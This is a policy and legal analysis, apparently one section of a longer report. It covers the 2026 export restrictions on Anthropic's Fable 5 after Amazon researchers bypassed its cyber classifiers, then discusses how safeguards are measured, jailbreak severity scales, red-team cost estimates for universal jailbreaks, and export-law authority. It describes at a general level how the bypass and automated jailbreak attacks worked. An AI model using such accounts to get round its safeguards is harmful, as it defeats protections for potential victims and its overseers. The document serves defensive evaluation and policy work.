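Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. It lacks the cyber classifiers that Amazon's researchers had bypassed in Fable 5, so the "appropriate safeguards" in this letter can hardly have been classifiers that resist jailbreaks. Presumably, they were mostly limits on who could use the model. The Commerce Department could accept a model that answers dangerous questions because its users were identified. The public still had no access to Fable 5, even though it usually refuses such questions.

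Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, meaning the danger that they would reach users, or be put to uses, that the government wanted to block. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his post announcing the decision and another in which he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Legally, he had only removed a restriction he had imposed himself, but he described his department as having examined and approved a product, as a licensing authority would.

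Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on Wednesday 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune.

### Two accounts of the danger

In his June letter, Lutnick warned that a hostile intelligence service might get hold of the models. Other officials were concerned about the safeguards. They believed the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business. Sacks wrote that the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The two concerns are connected, because a foreign service that could reliably get past Fable 5's classifiers would have much the same tool that Anthropic offered only to vetted defenders.

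Anthropic denied that the bypass had unlocked the underlying model's dangerous capabilities, though it did not dispute how dangerous the model could be. On 12 June it wrote that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that, in comparison tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

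If those results are right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing that other models on the market couldn't already provide. The results are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's researchers had applied it to flaws that turned out to be easy to find. They don't show what the same prompts would have extracted from Fable 5 on a hard target. Finding out would require trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the only comparison it described used the flaws in Amazon's report.

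An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it hardly mattered that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Officials were worried about what else someone might get out of Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards.

Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and argued that blocking such questions would leave defenders unable to keep up with attackers. The Decoder quoted her calling the government's response "an own goal against us". According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from keepingpacenews, the signatories of the open letter also argued that similar capabilities were widely available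 and that the restriction weakened American defenders without doing much to constrain adversaries.

Accounts differed on how much evidence the government had. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If the other five companies brought separate findings, officials were judging Fable 5 on more than the report that Anthropic and Moussouris had read.

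Anthropic's conduct also counted against it. A senior official blamed its "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". If Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened", the source said. That suggests a quick concession on Friday morning might have avoided the controls, even if the bypass was as serious as officials claimed. It would also explain why the settlement focused so heavily on how Anthropic would treat the government in future.

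### What outsiders could check

The sequence of events is fairly well established. Bloomberg published Lutnick's 12 June letter four days after he sent it, reporters saw the later letters, and users could see when the models disappeared and returned.

In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details of the claims in the dispute remained unclear, as did whether third parties had validated them. Researchers could not repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models without Amazon's prompts and the code it tested. The public could not test Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July because it was switched off. It came back with a different classifier, so outsiders could not try the technique on the original safeguards once the dispute had begun.

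The public learned of the government's technical judgment mainly from Anthropic, the company being judged. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the Commerce Department, because such a high opinion of the old safeguards would be hard to reconcile with Lutnick's decision to stop the model over a way around them. When House members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. CAISI may have formed its opinion only after the letter, or it may have thought the safeguards strong in general but inadequate for a model this capable, but it isn't clear from Anthropic's summary which is true.

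Anthropic's main claim about the repair was that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but its announcement did not include the number of attempts or how much testers had varied the prompts. A classifier can recognise one technique very well and still miss similar ones.

### The settlement as a bargain

CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Both sides had reasons to reach one quickly, though not equally strong ones. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and every day offline gave its rivals an opportunity. The government risked shaking confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein noted, and was keeping a strong defensive tool from American organisations. But officials could end the restriction whenever they chose. They had told Anthropic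 they would do so once it had addressed their security concerns, and it was up to them to decide whether it had.

Anthropic's most visible concession was the new classifier, which causes more switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. By its own assessment, the technique the classifier was meant to block had allowed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", so the company made its product worse for honest customers to stop something it did not consider dangerous. It also launched a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

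Anthropic's promises for the future went further. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises three commitments identified in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would be "proactive" in finding and dealing with security risks, help the government develop protocols and standards for its present and future models, and report malicious activity to officials. Anthropic's own announcement that day gave a longer list, including early government access to future models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for joint work, and a shared industry standard.

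Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it wrote that the list combined existing work with new proposals. It also stood to gain from the arrangement. A common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it had begun to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, would give it grounds to object if an official again treated a minor bypass as an emergency. It also wanted the rules to apply equally to every frontier developer.

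The government dropped the licence requirement for both models. It also seems to have abandoned its demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass, since it accepted a classifier that Anthropic described as imperfect. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 without any new nationality check. This is surprising if one takes Lutnick's first letter at face value, since he had justified the controls by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. Officials most likely decided that a foreign agent's access mattered less if the safeguards would keep the model from helping with an attack.

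The letter of 30 June ends by reserving the Commerce Department's right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement". Lutnick had reserved a similar right on 26 June in case circumstances changed, and the later letter added a second ground, "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". If BIS had the legal power to impose the first requirement, it could presumably have imposed another without either clause, but the addition made the likely consequence of breaking the commitments explicit.

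The government also kept some influence after the formal restrictions ended. From 30 June, Anthropic needed no export licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, and the list in the annex no longer had a legal purpose. But when it announced the end of the controls, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to coordinate with the government to expand access to its other domestic and international partners. Anthropic had just lost both models for 18 days, and it evidently did not consider the decision entirely its own.

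### Which promises could Anthropic break?

A promise restrains a company only if someone can tell when the company breaks it. The table lists the main commitments. The last two come from Lutnick's letter and the others from Anthropic's announcement.

| Commitment | What would clearly break it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the government early access to models and their safeguards | Anthropic releases a far more capable model that officials have never seen | How early, and who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier |
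| Assign technical staff to work beside government testers | Testing begins and Anthropic sends nobody | How many people, and for how long |
| Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic confirms a universal jailbreak and keeps quiet | What counts as significant, and how soon is "quickly" |
| Share threat intelligence reports before publication | Officials first read a report on Anthropic's website | Whether an hour's notice would do |
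| Join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the executive order | Anthropic stays out | How much it must contribute |
| Provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research | Anthropic provides none | The amount |
| Work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry | Hard to name anything short of walking away | Nearly everything |
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Anthropic learns of a serious flaw and ignores it | Whether each new jailbreak counts as a failure |
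| Inform the government of malicious activity | Anthropic finds a foreign hacking campaign on its service and conceals it | How serious the activity must be |

The promises to share threat reports first, send staff and join the clearinghouse are the easiest to verify and among the easiest to keep. Early access matters more. It would be fairly easy to tell if Anthropic gave none, but a company and an official could disagree in good faith about whether three days were enough. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a number of days, whereas the executive order specifies 30.

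The vague terms of Anthropic's commitments may help the government more than the company, although vagueness usually favours the party that made the promise because courts hesitate to find a breach. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that the specific terms of the commitments were undisclosed and that the letter set no criteria for reinstating the licence requirement. The letter also did not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. If officials decided that the company had been slow to address a security risk, they could treat that as a breach and act on it immediately. Anthropic would then have to argue about the meaning of "proactively" while its models were offline.

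It is also uncertain which promises Lutnick's warning covered. He referred to Anthropic's "commitments", which may mean only the three in his letter or everything in the company's announcement. A cautious company would assume the wider reading. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), when Mike Allen asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, the secretary replied, "We trust Anthropic," and explained, "They've done what we asked," without referring to particular terms.

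## How can anyone tell whether a safeguard is good enough?

The Commerce Department approved Fable 5 without publishing a standard that its safeguards had to meet, and it had no accepted standard to adopt. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. The paper is about biology, but the dispute over Fable 5 showed that cybersecurity also lacks an agreed way to judge safeguards.

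### What an approving body would have to measure

Suppose officials have to decide whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is ready for the public. They would want to know at least four things:

- what share of harmful requests its safeguards block;
- what share of harmless requests they block by mistake;
- how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to get past them;
- how much dangerous help the attacker gets after that.

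The first figure is misleading without the second, because a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the two, with more weight on refusals. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes scoring easier but leaves out the hardest cases, such as a request to find the flaws in a piece of code.

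GovAI recommends that developers report the first two figures against shared benchmarks, so that Heron's maker, Larkfield, can't choose questions its classifier happens to handle well. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Current evaluations mostly test the safeguards around the model itself rather than access controls and monitoring. Such an evaluation would miss most of what protects Mythos 5, whose main safeguard is the list of people who may use it.

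Layers of safeguards are harder to judge together than one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early attempts by developers and outside researchers to write something like the safety cases used in other industries, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Some are also trying to estimate how much risk remains when all the safeguards work in combination.

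Officials would still need a pass mark, and developers haven't supplied one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, found no numerical threshold for deployment safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The policy calls for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information. Two people could disagree about whether the same test results show this.

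### Setting a classifier's threshold

A typical classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. To block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time, the developer needs a better classifier.

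Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier stops far more honest users than attackers. Suppose Heron gets 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The table shows three possible thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that pass each day | Harmless requests stopped each day |
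|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | about 500,000 |

At the middle setting, only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful, so Larkfield can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. The strict setting blocks nine more harmful requests a day, but also about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each harmful one. That might be worth it if the nine could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if they could only reveal flaws that a free scanner also finds.

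The table also overstates the classifier's protection because it assumes attackers ask once and give up. If each rewording of a blocked request had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 100 rewordings would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. But that protection comes from monitoring, which officials would not assess if they tested only the classifier.

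The 99% in this example covers harmful requests of every kind, whereas the "over 99%" Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

Figures for misuse in general look less impressive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method is one extra layer among several, so these aren't the detection rates of the whole system. They also measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both failed to flag would not count as a miss.

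Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards strict, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets a request slightly past the boundary may reach only the probably harmless material inside the margin.

Classifiers also block harmless requests from honest users. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered the classifier. In biology, the classifier at first covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic released a rewritten version in August 2026 that cut switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not rely on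 Fable 5. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, but gave no rate that outsiders could use to compare it with the June version.

### What expert attackers have found

Safeguards have improved, though the published results depend heavily on who is attacking. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's defences went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak. In 2025, government testers found several universal jailbreaks in earlier versions of the company's classifiers.

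The next month, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack that works without access to a model's internals. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. CNAS also reports, citing Anthropic's own technical report on Fable 5, that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks the model carries out as an agent. Many hours of red-teaming may therefore be weak evidence of how a safeguard would fare against the best team.

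In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to make results comparable by attacking four models in the same way. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one.

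| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across every field tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

This is probably the most useful kind of evidence for an approving body, because it measures an attacker's effort and allows comparison between companies. FAR.AI acknowledges that it has limits. The figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The researchers also held some attacks back. A cost of $14,000 may deter a lone criminal, but it is trivial for a foreign military intelligence service, the attacker Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named when he restricted Fable 5. Because a safeguard can be good enough against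 one kind of attacker and useless against another, GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" tied to different threats.

Newer models still appear to be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. However, one success is much less than a universal jailbreak and would rarely be enough to make a weapon.

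Test results also depend on how a jailbreak is defined. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on three quarters of requests within one field, while CNAS uses the term for added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Without a shared definition, it is hard to check a claim that testers found no universal jailbreak.

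Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. That same month, other officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic have guardrails nobody could bypass, and the agency's own published work gives a reason to reject that demand. Anyone judging a safeguard therefore has to decide which jailbreaks matter.

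### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing to draft a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. It published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026. The first two of its four criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
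|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

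The assessor adds the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy the technique is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the examples of a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

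An assessor may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. For example, the assessor could raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. Its announcement of 30 June specified a response only for the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. The announcement set no deadlines for lower levels, where most disputes are likely to arise, and no level at which a developer should take a model offline.

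The scale also grades one finding at a time. A model with no reported jailbreaks might have excellent safeguards, or nobody might have tried very hard to break them. An approving body would need test results like FAR.AI's to know which is true.

### The Amazon finding on this scale

As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's finding is CJS-0. Weaker models could produce the same results, so there was no capability gain and the other three criteria don't matter.

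The government's description would put the workaround near the opposite end of the scale. Officials believed it gave access to the Mythos model's full cyber abilities, which would earn the top score for capability gain and presumably a high one for breadth. It would also score high for ease because, by Anthropic's own account, it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

Discoverability is hard to score in this case. Amazon reported the technique privately, and the draft gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. But CNAS and Fox Business both report that several other companies had also jailbroken the model within days of its release. If they found the same technique independently, it was so easy to find that confidentiality offered little protection, and the score should be high.

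A single report could be rated anywhere from informational to critical, depending almost entirely on capability gain. The scale can't resolve that disagreement unless someone tries the technique on tasks that weaker models fail, an experiment missing from Anthropic's published comparison.

### A rising baseline

The severity of a jailbreak can change while the model and its safeguards stay the same, because capability gain is relative to what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

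This rule makes sense because blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that attackers can find with a free model doesn't stop the attackers, and it makes defenders slower to fix the flaw. Anthropic's classifiers are likewise meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find.

The models attackers can use without safeguards are improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers, and no government can recall the copies. If the gap holds, a classifier that stops attackers from using a closed model's new cyber ability gives defenders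 perhaps half a year to repair their systems, which is valuable only if they use the time.

The most capable models are also improving. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the British institute had built. A jailbreak of the newest model may therefore remain very serious even as jailbreaks of last year's models stop mattering.

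Measuring a jailbreak's severity against what is already available can understate the danger, increasingly so as the baseline rises. Suppose five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month. A jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the other four offer, so each company can truthfully report a small capability gain while attackers in general become much more capable. The draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", which might include a rival model that anyone can break for $24. If so, one developer's poor safeguards would also lower the measured severity of everyone else's jailbreaks.

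An absolute threshold, like the classified one the NSA sets for covered frontier models, avoids this problem, but if it stays fixed, ordinary models will eventually exceed it and officials will spend their time on systems that add nothing to the danger. An approving body probably needs both measures. It can use the relative one to decide whether blocking a particular model would help, and the absolute one to tell when the total danger calls for something other than safeguards, such as faster repair of vulnerable software.

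### The CNAS proposals

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government adopt a routine for handling reported jailbreaks so that officials would not have to improvise again. CAISI and the NSA would first meet monthly with developers to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead, since the advantage had already shifted during 2026.

The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new reports of attacks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share the result within government and authorise public disclosure when that was safe. In June, this process would have supplied much of the evidence missing from the dispute over Amazon's finding.

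CNAS proposes its own four criteria. "Universality" is close to the companies' "breadth", and "unlocks", the danger of what the jailbreak releases, is close to their "capability gain". "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. "Depth", which has no direct counterpart in the companies' draft, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Including it seems an improvement, because an intruder who has to break the model again at every step is much slower than one who breaks it once.

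The response would then depend on the severity. CNAS lists measures in rising order: fixing the specific jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own security. A list like this might have led officials to consider identity checks for Fable 5 before shutting everyone out. But CNAS doesn't attach scores to the measures, so two officials could agree on the facts and still choose different ones.

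CAISI may not have enough staff for the process, especially if it had to reproduce every report. Whoever controlled disclosure could keep a dangerous technique out of circulation, but could also delay news that embarrassed a company or an agency.

### Should companies write the scale?

The draft scale comes from companies with products to protect. Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt a framework owned and maintained by the companies it evaluates, just as they doubt a software vendor's scores for its own vulnerabilities. The capability-gain rule gives this objection some support, because a score of zero ends the assessment, and a developer that chooses the comparison models and the test tasks has a good chance of finding a comparison that produces a zero. Anthropic chose both when it assessed the Amazon finding.

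Defenders of the draft can point out that its drafters are rivals. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5, and any company that wants lenient treatment for itself has to accept it for its competitors. Their rivalry is only partly reassuring, because they would all benefit from a scale on which few findings justify a shutdown. The rule that assessors can raise a level but not lower it is a better protection, though the draft doesn't specify who decides to raise it. The companies also have the most experience of real attacks. Anthropic has called for rules "codified in strong regulation", so it isn't asking for the voluntary scale to be the final standard.

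The objection is stronger against companies applying the scale than against their drafting it. If CAISI chose the comparison models and ran the tests, as CNAS proposes, a developer would have far less room to argue for a lower score. A neutral body could take over the drafting. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities with founding members from NIST, the NSA, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member too.

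Outside testers aren't wholly free of the companies' influence either. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists of defences that developers already use. Companies with weaker safeguards would find it hard to call the standard unrealistic, but the leading companies' current practice determines how strict it is. If even the best safeguards were inadequate, a model could meet the standard and still be too dangerous to release.

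Neutral ownership would not prevent misuse of the scores. Software security has had a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for nearly two decades, and US agencies long based their repair deadlines on it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that takes such facts into account. A jailbreak score would have the same limitation, because a technique that makes a customer-service chatbot misbehave could do far more damage in an agent that controls a company's live systems.

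## Did the Commerce Department have the legal power to stop Fable 5?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export law to restrict Fable 5, and no court ruled on whether he read it correctly. Commerce could probably control the export of a frontier model's weights, but Fable 5's users never receive the weights. To restrict their access, Commerce had to argue that each answer to a foreign user was an export of the model, which was a much weaker case. An agreed scale for jailbreaks might have helped officials judge how serious the Fable 5 workaround was, but it would not have given them the power to restrict the model.

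### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS applies to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company normally works out for itself whether it needs a licence by checking its product, destination and customer against published rules. BIS can also send an is-informed letter telling a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

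Lutnick cited two authorities. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as telling a person that a licence is required. But in the text published by FindLaw, it covers only technology that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period.

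The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The regulation defines that use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items for a military intelligence service. Using Fable 5 to break into a bank would not obviously qualify. However, the regulation also appears to cover any use for a military intelligence service, such as Russia's GRU, so Lutnick probably didn't have to link the model to a particular weapon.

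Anthropic could have applied for licences for its foreign customers, but it had little prospect of getting them because BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a "presumption of denial".

For the letter to be lawful in full, three things had to be true:

1. Fable 5 is technology, or another kind of item, that export law controls.
2. Anthropic exports it whenever the model answers a foreign user.
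3. The risk from foreign military intelligence justifies a rule that covers every foreign national in the world.

### Is the model a controlled item?

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. A model's absence from the list doesn't by itself defeat Commerce's authority, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR.

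The government still has to say what kind of item Fable 5 is. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary" for the development, production or use of another item, while the EAR uses "required". As Mayer Brown points out, Lutnick's letter did not name the items for which Fable 5 was necessary.

Calling the model software would avoid that problem but create another. A "deemed export", which is a release to a foreign national inside the United States, can involve technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs). A model's weights are arguably closer to object code, since nobody can read them as instructions. If so, classifying Fable 5 as software would leave Commerce with no rule covering its release to the French student in Ohio.

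Section 4817 also poses a procedural problem. To impose interim controls under that section, the government would need to point to an interagency identification broad enough to include Fable 5, a model that had been public for three days.

Anthropic might also have invoked the EAR's exception for published software, which covers software that its maker has widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. It seems stronger for an open-weight model than for Fable 5, which the public could use but not copy.

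Another exception protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from emergency sanctions. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions statute contains this exception but the EAR do not. However, section 4817(b)(4) incorporates the same exception, so it would apply to at least one of Lutnick's two authorities. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is unsettled.

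### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns text, while its weights stay on the server. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of technology. BIS had considered similar services in three advisory opinions, which companies relied on for years.

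In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it had no nationality check. If the 2009 reasoning applied to Fable 5, it would never have needed one. But the customers in the 2009 opinion ran programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running. Anthropic supplies the model, and the model's answers may contain technical knowledge that the customer never had.

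In 2011, BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers have stored. It reasoned that the provider does not, because it is not an "exporter". Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that people who give a foreign national access to controlled technology are deemed exporters even if they export nothing in the ordinary sense. The BIS opinion would be of little help to Anthropic's foreign researchers, since they may handle the company's own weights rather than customers' files.

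The closest match is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It dealt with customers who use a seller's software on a remote server without downloading it, as Fable 5's users do. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign government users ran specially restricted encryption software. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. That caveat is the strongest support for the government's position in the three opinions.

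Advisory opinions depend on the facts the applicant describes, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two covered only a limited range of scenarios. All three opinions are still awkward for Commerce, and they remained on the BIS website when Mayer Brown analysed Lutnick's letter at the end of June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or source code.

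The government's strongest reply concerns distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so it can hardly dismiss the danger. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an effort in Congress to have NIST help counter foreign distillation campaigns against US models.

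Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed release of the source. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions. The risk of distillation might justify limiting accounts that send suspicious volumes of traffic, but it is a poor reason to treat one question from one foreigner as an export of the whole model.

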